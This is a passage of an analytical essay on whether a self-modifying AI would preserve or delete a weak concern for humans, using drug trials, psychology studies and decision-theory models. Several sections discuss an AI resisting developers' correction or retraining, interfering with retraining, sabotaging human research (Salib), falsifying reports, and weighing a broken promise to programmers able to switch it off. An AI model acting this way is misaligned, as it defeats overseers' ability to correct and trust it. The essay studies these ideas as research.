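The researchers also ran a laboratory session in which participants could earn money by putting off their favourite drink for up to 50 minutes, and then had two hours in which they could drink. Semaglutide reduced the amount people drank, but it made no detectable difference to how long they held out or whether they drank at all. This is a little surprising on Ainslie's account, because waiting should be easier when the drink is worth less. But the trial was small and could easily have missed an effect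 on waiting.

In *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026) gave a higher dose for 26 weeks to 54 people who had obesity and were seeking help with their drinking. Another 54 received a placebo, and everyone could have up to ten sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. At the start, participants drank heavily on about 17 days in 30. The share of heavy drinking days fell by 41 percentage points with semaglutide and by 26 with the placebo. Craving scores, on a scale from 0 to 30, fell by 9.2 points with semaglutide and by 6.1 with the placebo.

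About two thirds of the improvement therefore happened without the drug. Many participants could also have guessed what they were taking, since 57 percent of the semaglutide group had nausea, compared with 7 percent of the placebo group. Guessing might have influenced the cravings they reported, but it is less likely to explain why a blood marker of recent drinking fell in the semaglutide group and stayed level in the placebo group.

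The researchers collected no data on drinking after treatment ended, according to the medical news outlet AJMC (2026). The trial therefore does not show whether the craving returns, as lost weight does, when people stop the injections. Klausen and colleagues also call for larger trials in people without obesity.

Drug companies developed semaglutide for diabetes and obesity, and its effect on drinking came as a surprise. *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, an editorial from September 2026, lists several possible causes: a change in how the brain processes reward, the weight loss itself, an aversion produced by the treatment, or some combination of these. If the first is right, reducing one motive can weaken another that the person never meant to change. Most heavy drinkers who want help would welcome this side effect. But an AI that reduced the strength of one troublesome aim might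 weaken a minor value in the same way, without deciding to give it up.

### Which of their own traits people would change

Many people would gladly be rid of excessive hunger or a craving for alcohol, but are much more reluctant to change some other parts of themselves. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, asked young, healthy people about taking drugs to enhance their abilities and character.

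The participants rated 19 traits by how fundamental each was to a person's identity. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists them from least to most fundamental, starting with reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness and ending with self-confidence, empathy and kindness. Participants were least willing to enhance the traits they considered most fundamental. Only 13 percent would enhance their empathy and 9 percent their kindness, the lowest figures for any trait, according to Carter's *Putting a Price on Empathy* (2015). The concern they mentioned most often was authenticity. How morally acceptable they found an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves.

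The comparison with AI is weaker because the question was about adding kindness, not removing it. Someone who turns down a pill for extra kindness might also turn down one that took some away, especially if she refuses because she wants to remain herself. But she may have other reasons. Commenters on the blog Overcoming Bias suggested that more kindness would get in the way of a person's other goals, and that people dislike admitting they lack it. The first reason would favour a pill that reduced kindness.

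The reluctance also depended on wording. Advertising that presented a pill as enabling a person's fundamental self, rather than enhancing it, raised interest and removed the preference for changing less fundamental traits. Carter notes that the researchers tested this wording on social comfort, which people consider less fundamental than kindness, so it might not work as well for kindness.

Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin asked a more general question in *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* They had 800 people rate their own traits and say how much they wanted to change each one. People wanted to change traits such as honesty, compassion and fairness less than traits such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness, even after the researchers accounted for how much of each trait they already had. The 958 acquaintances who rated these people also wanted them to change less in moral traits than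 in other traits. Again, most of the changes people had in mind were presumably improvements, so neither study shows how many would accept a loss of compassion in exchange for something else.

### Do people leave weak motives alone?

An optimist could conclude that people use their power over themselves against strong motives that burden them, and leave alone weak ones that burden them little. If an AI did the same, it might not bother to remove a slight concern for humans. The claim about strong motives has decent support. People accept weekly injections and a good deal of nausea to reduce their hunger, and anxiety is among the traits they most want to change.

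There is much less evidence that people deliberately keep their weak motives, because they have rarely had the choice. No drug on the market removes a mild fondness for a distant cousin, for example, and few people would buy one. Even if most people refused such a drug, they might only be avoiding the trouble of taking it.

Suppose a woman loses one hour a year to her fondness for an old hobby, after allowing for the pleasure she gets from it, and expects to live another 50 years. Removing the fondness would save her 50 hours. If that required a five-minute injection every week, the injections would take about 217 hours, so she would do better to keep the fondness. If a single one-minute edit removed it permanently, she would do better to have the edit, even though her feelings about the hobby are the same in both cases. An AI that can edit itself easily and expects to last a long time is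 closer to the second case, so we may learn little about what it would do from human tolerance of weak motives.

Kindness doesn't fit the optimist's account very well either. It isn't weak in most people. They will sometimes give up sleep, money and careers to look after others, yet few seek treatment to stop caring. The studies of enhancement suggest that kindness is protected instead because people see it as part of who they are. They rarely feel that way about hunger, so a dieter whose hunger fades loses nothing she values.

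A concern that makes up a millionth of an AI's values might not have this protection. The concern could be protected if the AI saw caring about humans as part of its character, since a trait can be central to an agent's self-image without taking up much of its time or resources. But the effect of the advertising suggests that people's sense of what belongs to their identity is fairly flexible, and an AI's might be too.

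### Whether kindness needs a continuing reward

People may also stay kind because making others happy keeps rewarding them, as Herd suggested. If genes build the circuits that make a friend's smile pleasant, people can't simply decide to stop enjoying it. Someone who resolved to become callous would still feel a small reward whenever she slipped and helped a friend. That reward would push her back toward kindness much as hunger pushes people to eat, though probably less strongly.

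An AI that became kind because training rewarded kindness could stay kind after the rewards ended, but its kindness might fade if reward is needed to maintain it as well as to create it.

The alcohol trials are somewhat relevant here, because a craving for alcohol is a learned motive. In the trial by Hendershot and colleagues, semaglutide's effects were mostly small in the first four weeks and larger in the next four. If the drug works by making alcohol less rewarding, a motive someone has had for years can weaken within two months when its reward shrinks. But the dose also doubled after the first four weeks, and nausea or weight loss might explain the change. Neither alcohol trial measured how much participants cared about other people.

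Everyday experience seems to suggest that concern for others doesn't depend on reward. Parents go on loving children who haven't spoken to them in years, and people give anonymously to strangers who will never thank them. A defender of the reward theory can reply that imagining the child or the stranger being happy activates the same reward circuits. That may be correct, but it makes the theory hard to test by watching how people behave. Researchers would have to turn down the reward itself and see whether concern for others faded.

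An AI has no such circuits unless its developers build something equivalent. They may reward it during training for showing concern about people, but those rewards stop when training ends. If human kindness depends on continuing reward, the fact that it lasts a lifetime is poor evidence that an AI's kindness would last after the rewards stop.

A good reply to this is that a trained network needs no upkeep. A brain changes constantly, and people gradually forget a language they stop speaking, but a network's parameters stay the same unless something alters them. If developers stored a copy of a model for ten years and then ran it with the same software and settings, it would respond to a question just as it would have on the first day. Any slight concern it had for humans would remain, even if nothing had rewarded that concern in the meantime. On this view, kindness in people needs enforcement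 partly because brains are so changeable, and an AI can do without that enforcement.

The reply works for a network that everyone leaves alone. But teaching a network new tasks can overwrite what it learned earlier, even if nobody intends this. An AI that rewrites its own parameters could do the same to itself, by accident or on purpose. Developers could try to enforce concern for people by regularly retraining the system, but an AI with enough control over itself could interfere with the retraining, much as people have begun to use drugs to reduce their own hunger.

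Stable parameters would also preserve the result of an edit. If an AI deleted its concern for humans, the concern would still be missing ten years later, whereas a dieter's body restores her hunger once she stops suppressing it.

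## An agent that can edit its own utility function

An AI that deleted its concern for humans might never regain it, so it matters whether the AI would have a reason to delete it. The usual answer is that it would not, because an agent deciding whether to change its goals can judge the change only by the goals it has now.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). In a March 2008 conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he imagines a malicious arsonist suggesting to an agent that loves books that it adopt the goal of burning them. If the agent agreed, it would later work against everything it now wants, so while it still loves books it has a strong reason to refuse. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the same point about an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it came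 to want as few as possible, there would probably be fewer paperclips.

The argument covers weak values as well as strong ones. Suppose an agent's utility function gives A a weight of 0.999 and B a weight of 0.001. The agent can already pursue A alone, without deleting B, whenever that gives the highest total. If it devotes some resources to B, it does so because the gain from B adds more to the total than the loss from A takes away. By its present standards, the plan it would follow without B is at best as good as its current plan, so it has no reason to delete B.

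A dieter judges her hunger by her other aims and finds it a nuisance. Omohundro's agent has no separate standard by which to judge B a nuisance, because its utility function already includes everything it cares about.

Omohundro also expects AIs to write their goals down. Developers may leave a system's goals implicit in a complicated algorithm, but an agent that expects to rewrite itself needs to specify what its later versions should pursue. A minor value such as B could be lost in this step. If the agent worked out its goals by studying its own behavior, it might overlook B, which affected only a thousandth of its choices, and then protect a utility function that omitted it.

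### When an agent would change its goals anyway

Omohundro lists three exceptions. An agent's utility function might refer to itself, such as by including a wish that the stored function have the value zero, though he considers this case very obscure. An agent might delete part of its function to save storage if it expects never to use that part. And it might add a desire to retaliate even when retaliating harms it, then reveal this desire to deter a potential attacker.

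Of the exceptions, storage is the greatest threat to a minor value. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once the AI has settled the conjecture, half of its utility function is irrelevant, but deleting that half would only free memory.

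That benefit would usually be tiny. Suppose storing B takes a billionth of the agent's resources, and satisfying B completely is worth 0.001 on a scale where satisfying everything is worth 1. The agent should keep B if there is more than about one chance in a million that B will make that difference. A value written as a line of code would take much less than a billionth of the agent's resources to store, though one spread across billions of parameters might take more.

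Outside pressure can also change an agent's goals. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products, and that a defeated one would rather keep only some of its original goals than be destroyed. In both cases the agent judges the offer by its old goals.

The philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the argument itself. The kind of rationality at issue requires an agent to take the means to its ends. An abandoned goal is no longer one of the agent's ends, so they conclude that abandoning it breaks no requirement. An obvious reply is that the agent still has the goal while it is deciding. Even if their objection succeeds, it concerns what rationality requires. A developer would also want to know what a particular machine will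 do, which depends on how the machine evaluates its own future.

### Three ways to judge a rewritten future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into mathematics. In their model, an agent acts in steps. At each step it does something in the world and also chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. It can choose any function it likes, at no cost. It values a plan by adding up scores over time:

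V = s₁ + γs₂ + γ²s₃ + …

Here each s is a score between 0 and 1 for the situation at that step, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count less. An agent's behaviour depends on which utility function produces the scores and on whether the agent foresees how an edit would change what it does.

The paper's example is an AI that plays chess by typing its moves and receives rewards for winning. It discovers that, because of a bug, typing a certain command will make its utility function return 1 whatever happens. To use numbers that are not from the paper, suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the AI currently scores 0.6 at each step. Continuing to play is then worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6.

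A hedonistic agent, as Everitt and colleagues define it, scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. After the edit, every step would score 1, for the maximum total of 10, so the agent makes the edit. The paper proves that this is an optimal choice for any hedonistic agent. In the worst case, the agent would then care only about surviving to keep receiving its scores.

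An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function but assumes that it will keep acting as it does now, however it changes itself. So it expects a total of 6 with or without the edit. Because it is indifferent, it might make the edit, or damage itself in some other way, by accident.

A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it foresees that after the edit it would have no reason to play well. If its careless moves earned 0.1 per step by its present standards, the edit would be worth about 1 instead of 6, so it does not make the edit. Everitt and colleagues prove that every later version of such an agent will also act optimally by the original utility function in any situation it actually reaches. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its calculations.

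The two faulty designs endanger minor values no more than major ones. The hedonistic agent's edit would remove both A and B, and the ignorant agent could lose either. A realistic agent keeps B for the same reason it keeps A.

However, the proof assumes that the agent knows exactly what each edit will do. It also covers only the utility function, not the information that reaches it. Everitt and colleagues note that even a realistic chess player might tamper with the chessboard program to make it report wins. Similarly, an AI that cared about reports about humans, rather than humans themselves, could keep that concern and falsify the reports.

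Goal preservation also makes an AI harder to correct. Omohundro's chess robot would resist anyone who tried to make it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. An agent with B at 0.001 would resist developers who tried to raise B to 0.5. Everitt and colleagues add that if an AI's utility function changes as it learns about values, a realistic agent will want to stop learning. An AI meant to develop more concern for humans over time might then keep that concern at whatever strength it had early on.

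### What a strength of 0.001 buys

An agent can keep B in its utility function and still spend nothing on it. Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", an agent should keep moving resources to wherever the next unit adds the most utility. How much B receives then depends on how quickly the utility added by each further unit falls for A and for B.

Let a and b be the fractions of its resources that the agent spends on A and B, so that a + b = 1. If both values are linear, meaning that each further unit is worth as much as the last, the agent maximises

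U = 0.999a + 0.001b

A unit spent on A always adds 999 times as much utility as a unit spent on B. The agent therefore spends everything on A, and B gets nothing however many resources the agent gains. It has no reason to delete B except to save storage, and little reason to stop anyone else from deleting it.

If both values are logarithmic, each doubling of resources is worth the same, and the agent maximises

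U = 0.999 ln a + 0.001 ln b

An extra unit is now worth 0.999/a if spent on A and 0.001/b if spent on B. These are equal when a is 0.999 and b is 0.001, so B gets 0.1 percent, the same as its strength. The logarithm of b also falls without limit as b approaches zero, so such an agent would never knowingly leave B with nothing.

Concern for living humans may be more like a value that a small, fixed provision satisfies. Suppose B is fully satisfied if it receives a fraction c of the resources and not satisfied at all otherwise, while A is linear. The agent's total utility is 0.999(1 − c) + 0.001 if it makes the provision and 0.999 if it refuses. It therefore makes the provision only if c is below 0.001/0.999, or about 0.1 percent. Here c has to include everything A loses through the provision, including losses from delays and from guarding against human interference. Greenblatt's estimate for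 sparing humans is well under a billionth, which is far below this limit and would still be below the limit for an agent whose concern had a strength of one in a million.

A minor value can even end up with nearly everything. Suppose A is logarithmic, B is linear, and resources are measured in units instead of fractions. If a is the number of units already spent on A, an extra unit adds 0.999/a to the agent's utility when spent on A and 0.001 when spent on B. These are equal when a is 999, so the agent spends its first 999 units on A and every later one on B. With a million units, it spends 99.9 percent of them on its minor value. The switching point depends on the size of a unit, so the weight of 0.001 means little here until someone fixes the scale.

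### If the values have not merged

These calculations assume that a single utility function already sets the trade-off between A and B. An AI might instead have separate values that compete to control its actions, like the shards in Udell's account. The power to edit matters much more in that case, because A on its own gives no weight to B.

One way to model a compromise is the bargaining rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It selects the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. When a fixed stock of resources is divided between two linear values, each gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of the rest.

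| What happens without a deal | A would get | B would get | B's share under the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither gets anything | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| They obstruct each other, wasting a fifth of the resources | 79.92% | 0.08% | 10.08% |
| A deletes B, which uses up 1% of the resources | 99% | 0 | 0.5% |
| A deletes B at no cost | 100% | 0 | 0 |

B does surprisingly well in the first two cases because Nash's rule ignores how much the agent as a whole favours A. Other versions of the rule allow for unequal bargaining power. If A had 999 times B's bargaining power, B would get 0.1 percent in both cases.

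B has nothing to bargain with if the AI can easily delete it. B would have more protection if it were hard to delete without side effects, for example because the parameters that store it also store skills that A depends on. But this protection would shrink as the AI got better at editing itself.

Taking turns is even less secure. If B controlled one decision in a thousand, chosen at random, it would have a small but steady influence over ordinary decisions. But if the value in control can also make permanent edits, whichever value gets the first turn could delete the other, and A has a 99.9 percent chance of getting that turn. The smoker's permanent edit similarly depended on which motive was stronger when she made it.

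A would also have a reason to act quickly. Over a thousand turns, B has about a 63 percent chance of getting control at least once, and it could then delete A. To be safe, A only needs to take away B's access to the editing controls, but B would then depend entirely on A's restraint.

### Why competing parts might merge

Omohundro observes that an agent made of many parts often behaves irrationally as a whole because its parts, though each rational, conflict with one another. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that such parts have a reason to merge. In their example, the two of them, John and David, have to share a pizza.

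John and David both like sausage best and plain cheese least. Of the other toppings, John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. They have one pizza and receive a few random offers to swap it for another, and either of them can veto any swap. John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. So they miss chances to move from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

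Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy and David gives up his veto on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. One of them could lose out if one kind of swap came up much more often than the other. To prevent that, they can let chance decide whether each veto lapses, and set the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The only difference is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom.

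For example, they might get mushroom 30 percent of the time and pepperoni 20 percent without the contract, and the reverse with it. Each values pepperoni one point more than mushroom, so both would gain a tenth of a point on average.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that parts can keep gaining from such contracts until they act on one utility function, unless the bargaining breaks down. They think a single agent with unresolved preferences has the same incentive to modify itself. In a similar case, the shards of Turner's diamond AI interfere with each other until they agree on a utility function.

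Merging could help or hurt a minor value, depending on the terms. In the pizza example, each party has a full veto regardless of its strength. If B traded its veto for a linear term with strength 0.001, it would gain nothing from the trade. A guaranteed share or a logarithmic term would be much better. The parties could also agree to a lottery that gave B a 0.1 percent chance of controlling everything. B's average share would then match its strength, but B would get nothing 999 times out of 1,000.

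### Promises an AI could bind itself to keep

An agreement between values is useful only if something enforces it. Ainslie's smoker can resolve to abstain, but she can't make her future self keep the resolution. An AI might be able to write the agreement into the code that governs its later choices.

Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a story about a paperclip-making AI whose programmers can still switch it off. It considers promising to look after them, but it would break the promise once it was safe, and they would probably realise this. So it changes its utility function to care about their desires as much as about paperclips. Later it adds a concern for the rest of humanity, then makes its code easier to read so that the programmers can check that its goals have changed. When it becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. It also searches itself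 for any hidden mechanism its earlier self might have installed to restore the old goals.

A minor value inside an AI could gain the same kind of protection. If a stronger value, A, needed the cooperation of a minor value, B, early on, the two could agree on a merged utility function that guaranteed B a share. A realistic agent would then protect all of that function, including B's share, even once A no longer needed B. But they would have to agree while deleting B would still hurt A. B must also be able to make an agreement, and Udell expected shards that can plan to bypass those that can't.

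Miller and colleagues think an AI would usually change its goals in this way only if it expects to do better by its old standards, it cares how others treat it, and others can see at least part of its utility function. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent around would have no such reason to change.

Fierce competition has the opposite effect. At the end of the story, the AI meets thousands of rivals, and each gains a slight advantage by giving up more of its original goals for whatever makes the others treat it well. The paperclip maker is left with only a small concern for paperclips. An AI that can take on a concern for others to win their trust could also bargain away one it already has.

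### Whether an agent has to settle every preference

Some philosophers deny that an agent has to merge its values to avoid wasting opportunities. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes a rule for agents that leave some pairs of options unranked. The agent considers the plans it still finds acceptable and avoids any that was clearly worse than another from the start. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. In the pizza example, the rule would stop an agent from choosing a plan that ended in mushroom if another ended in pepperoni, but the agent could still have no preference between mushroom and anchovy.

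A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule only moves the problem to the start, because the agent settles its preferences when it chooses a plan. That seems partly right, since an agent's behaviour may look the same whether it has settled a preference or just committed to a plan. In practice, Wentworth and Lorell's contracts may take a lot of work to arrange, and parties who hide what a deal is worth to them don't always reach one that would benefit both.

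It isn't obvious which side's view would be better for minor values. If B keeps a veto, it can block any change that would harm humans, however weak B is. But Petersen's rule doesn't guarantee a veto. An agent with no preference between a plan that spares humans and one that produces more of A may choose either.

### Values that disagree about the facts

Wentworth and Lorell assume that John and David have the same beliefs about which swaps are likely. If two parties have different beliefs, an agreement that looks good to both can shift control from one to the other. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) worked out how this happens when one machine acts for several owners.

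In the paper's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. If the robot splits the cake evenly, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, although one of them will get nothing.

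No fixed strengths for Alice and Bob would produce this arrangement. Critch and Russell prove that the robot must multiply each owner's strength by the probability that owner gave to what the robot has observed, so the owner who predicts better gains influence over the robot. Otherwise, another policy would be better for one owner without being worse for the other.

Suppose a minor value B and a major value A each come with their own beliefs, and their strengths start at 0.01 and 0.99. The odds in B's favour are 0.01/0.99, or 0.0101. The agent then makes ten observations. B's beliefs gave each a probability of 0.6, and A's gave each a probability of 0.9. The new odds are

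0.0101 × (0.6/0.9)¹⁰ = 0.000175

B has lost more than 98 percent of its strength without anyone deleting it. The agent would initially have spent up to about 1 percent of its resources on a fixed provision for B, and now it would spend less than 0.02 percent. If B's beliefs assigned zero probability to an event that then happened, B would lose all its strength permanently.

The effect can also favour a minor value. If B were the better predictor by the same margin, its odds would rise to about 0.58, giving it 37 percent of the total strength. Each party accepts the arrangement in advance because each trusts its own predictions.

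*The self-unalignment problem*, an essay about conflicting parts within a person, calls it "somewhat cruel" that goals that are easy to compute tend to gain strength. A part with limited computing power has to divide it between working out what it wants and predicting the world, so an easily computed goal leaves more power for prediction. Counting paperclips would take an AI much less work than deciding what a person would want after careful thought. An AI's concern for humans might then weaken because it was complicated.

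If A and B rely on the same predictions, however, they give every observation the same probability, so the ratio in the calculation is always 1 and their strengths never change. This may well be true of values within a single neural network, since they can all draw on what the network has learned about the world. Strengths are more likely to shift when separate AIs with different beliefs merge, or when a system's modules make their own forecasts. Critch and Russell also assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, so sharing evidence before making the agreement could reduce or remove the shift.

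### An AI that declines to improve itself

An AI may want to keep its goals but have no reliable way to pass them on to a more capable version of itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Salib (2024) argues that such an AI would have the same reason to fear that version as humans have to fear a powerful AI.

Suppose developers reward an AI for making paperclips, and it comes to value bending metal because that is how it earned its rewards. It then trains a more capable successor with the same rewards. The successor finds it more efficient to cast paperclips in moulds, and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paperclips, as the developers wanted, but the original AI would regard it as a failure and a dangerous rival.

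The original AI could try to write the goal of bending metal directly into its successor, but it would have to find that goal among billions of parameters, which is as hard for the AI as for its developers. Making exact copies of itself might not help either. If the AI wants to bend as much metal as possible itself, each copy will want to do the same and will compete with it for metal. Running on faster hardware looks safer, although Salib thinks even a large increase in speed could change what an AI cares about.

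His forecast depends on the order in which AIs gain three abilities: seeing the danger of a successor with different goals, improving themselves, and making sure that a successor shares their goals. He thinks the abilities will probably come in that order, since many people understand the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody yet knows how to make sure that an AI shares their goals. In that case, AIs of roughly human ability would refuse to improve themselves until they had solved that last problem, and progress would level off for a time if the decision were theirs. AI has kept advancing since he wrote, but developers still decide when to train new models, so this does little to test his forecast.

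Salib considers whether competition would force AIs to improve themselves anyway, as it seems to force companies to keep building more capable systems. He suggests AIs might avoid this by letting each other inspect their code, and might even sabotage human research to stop people from building more capable rivals.

While such a pause lasted, a minor value would be safe along with everything else. But an AI would weigh the risk of a change by how much utility it could lose. Suppose A is half satisfied and B is fully satisfied, so that total utility is 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 = 0.5005. An upgrade would raise A to 0.6 but destroy B, giving 0.5994. If the upgrade also had a one in five chance of destroying A, its expected value would be 0.4795, and the AI would refuse it. If the AI could remove the risk to A, it would accept the upgrade and lose B.

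This trade never comes up in Everitt and colleagues' model, because their agent can choose any edit, including one that improves its performance on A and leaves B alone. Real upgrades may change many things at once. The AI would then have to do extra work to preserve B, and by its own standards that work would be worth at most about a tenth of a percent of its resources.

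## An AI that reflects on its curiosity and its kindness

An AI that upgrades itself may destroy a minor value as a side effect. It might also remove a motive on purpose, because it has found a better way to achieve what the motive achieved. Yudkowsky and Soares use curiosity as an example of such a motive in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they think kindness would be at risk too.

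### Replacing curiosity with a calculation

In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that training has given an impulse to investigate whatever surprises it. After becoming much smarter, the AI examines itself. It sees that the impulse helped because information is often useful, and that it can now estimate how useful a particular piece of information would be. So it removes the impulse and relies on these estimates.

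Decision theorists call this quantity the value of information, meaning how much better an agent can expect to do if it learns something before it acts. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that treasure worth 1,000 lies under an odd patch of ground, and digging costs 20. Digging blindly is worth 10 − 20 = −10 on average, so the agent shouldn't dig. If a scan could show for certain whether the treasure was there, the agent would dig one time in a hundred and gain 980, an average of 9.8, so it should pay up to 9.8 for the scan. A curious animal might spend 15 investigating the same patch, and ignore a dull-looking one that was more likely to hide something.

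*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another page of the supplement, answers the objection that nobody can calculate the benefit of a discovery they don't foresee. Yudkowsky and Soares argue there that an AI could study past cases in which idle exploration turned out to be useful. It might decide always to investigate a strange squawking in the bathroom, but to look at discoloured soil only when doing so takes little effort. They doubt that human curiosity is close to optimal, since people were long satisfied with the explanation that Thor throws lightning bolts, and students are often bored by the much more useful mathematics of how lightning works.

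The thought experiment needs four premises:

- The impulse is a shortcut to something else the AI wants.
- The AI has no attachment to the shortcut.
- A better method exists.
- The AI is able to make the change.

In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares defend the last premise by suggesting that an AI might learn to understand its own parameters or build a successor that is easier to understand.

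The idea that some method works better than curiosity has decent support. A commenter on Soares's post *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* describes a fleet of robots that pool everything they learn. Each robot could stick to one hypothesis until the robot succeeded or was destroyed, and the shared model would learn from the result. The fleet would explore very well without any robot being curious. Another commenter expects powerful AIs to have a drive like curiosity anyway, because it is a very effective way to learn during training. This is compatible with the thought experiment, which starts with an AI that has the drive and is about what happens to that drive later.

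Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would most likely do this work by pure calculation, but they aren't certain. They allow that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did.

### Whether the AI is attached to the impulse

In his post, Soares separates three things that people call curiosity: behaviour that finds things out, a drive that produces this behaviour, and a fondness for curiosity as something good in itself. Any agent with difficult aims needs the behaviour, but it could manage without the drive or the fondness. Yudkowsky and Soares think the fondness depends on extra machinery in the human brain, and that this machinery also makes people feel some kinship with a raccoon fiddling with a sealed container.

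Learning what a drive is for does not have to weaken it. One commenter on *A mind needn't be curious* accepts that evolution produced the fear of death because it helped our ancestors reproduce, but would not be content to die after having a million offspring. They could, however, be persuaded to die for a goal that mattered to them personally. So an AI that discovers the purpose of its curiosity has a reason to replace it only if it cares about the purpose and not about being curious.

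Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI without curiosity would not add it. They imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It refuses to rebuild itself to pursue happiness, because that would mean fewer cubes. An AI that valued curiosity for its own sake could likewise refuse to delete it, because that would mean less curiosity. This is the formal case for goal preservation applied to a single motive.

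The thought experiment is therefore about an AI losing an impulse it never valued. A minor value is by definition something the agent cares about for its own sake, so the argument does not directly apply to minor values.

A habit and a weak value can be hard to tell apart. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of someone who drives to the same supermarket a hundred times and then, after moving to another city, is a little sad that she will never make the drive again. She made the drive only to buy groceries, but came to value it slightly for itself. An AI studying its own motives might mistake a slight fondness like this for a habit it no longer needs. It would have good reason to check carefully before deleting a motive that might be one of its main aims, but much less reason if the motive mattered at most a millionth as much.

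### Does kindness stand in for anything?

*Niceness is unnatural* describes kindness as a way our ancestors formed alliances and won trust, and so had more children. Soares lists other ways to get these benefits, such as being known for honesty, having a mind that others can easily read, or merging completely with potential allies.

However, a father who reads that love for children evolved to spread genes doesn't look for a more efficient way to spread them. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point themselves when they say that people would rather love a few children than spend all their time in sperm or egg donor clinics. They use the point to argue that an AI won't adopt its developers' goals merely because it understands them. But it also means that a kind AI need not abandon kindness merely because it understands why training made it kind.

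Whether kindness is a shortcut for an AI depends on why the AI is kind. If it helps people only because helping earned high ratings in training, it will stop when it finds an easier way to get high ratings, and it never had a minor value concerning people. But suppose it cares, slightly, whether people get what they want. No calculation could replace this concern the way one replaces curiosity, because the concern determines what the AI calculates. The AI might replace a warm feeling towards people with an estimate of how to help them, but people would lose little.

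If kindness really were a shortcut, it would be in more danger than curiosity. An AI that replaces its curiosity still investigates things, probably better than before. But an AI that was kind in order to win allies, and then became too powerful to need any, could delete its kindness without replacing it.

In one of Soares's intermediate examples, an AI is nice only when a smiling human is in front of its camera, much as people feel a stronger urge to save a drowning child they can see than a child in danger far away. When the AI notices the inconsistency, it might extend its niceness to distant people, but Soares worries that it might discard the niceness instead. It could also leave the inconsistency alone, as most people do. This would be more likely if the AI gained little by resolving it, which is probably true when the motive is very weak.

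### Endorsement as protection

A value seems safe from reflection if the agent approves of having it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this for strange values. An AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall will notice that this desire leads to such cheesecakes being baked, which it likes. By contrast, if it keeps making wrong predictions about biology experiments, it will want to fix that, because better predictions help with almost any goal. They expect that an AI that modifies itself for long enough will reach a reflective equilibrium, in which its core values hardly change.

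An AI with a slight concern for humans would endorse that concern on reflection, just as an AI that wants cheesecakes would endorse wanting them. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the brain, also expects that an AI that can plan ahead would preserve its goals. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he predicts that reflection would make such an AI better at pursuing its desires but would change the desires themselves very little, though he allows for complications when the AI discovers that its concepts don't fit the world.

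Byrnes expects future AIs to be ruthless by default because he thinks they will lack kindness from the start. But if one did have a slight concern for humans, his argument suggests that reflection alone would mostly preserve it. This is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky and Soares's view that an AI is liable to remove any traces of kindness when it reflects. They would probably reply that these traces will be blunt impulses, not values. The dispute would then return to whether the AI is attached to those impulses.

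People, by contrast, often want sweets and wish they didn't. Byrnes traces this to Approval Reward, a brain signal that makes it pleasant when someone else seems happy with you. He thinks it also responds when you only imagine what your friends and idols would think. On this account, the desires that people endorse are roughly the ones that would impress their friends and idols, and when people reflect, these desires lead them to plan against their other desires. This would explain why a dieter is glad to lose her hunger but few people would accept a change to their kindness. This is Byrnes's own hypothesis, though, and he says that researchers have not worked out all the details.

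### What a model may learn from human writing

An AI trained on human writing may have picked up some of this. Byrnes thinks today's language models behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward, because they imitate people who have it. He says he can't tell whether that would last as the models became more powerful.

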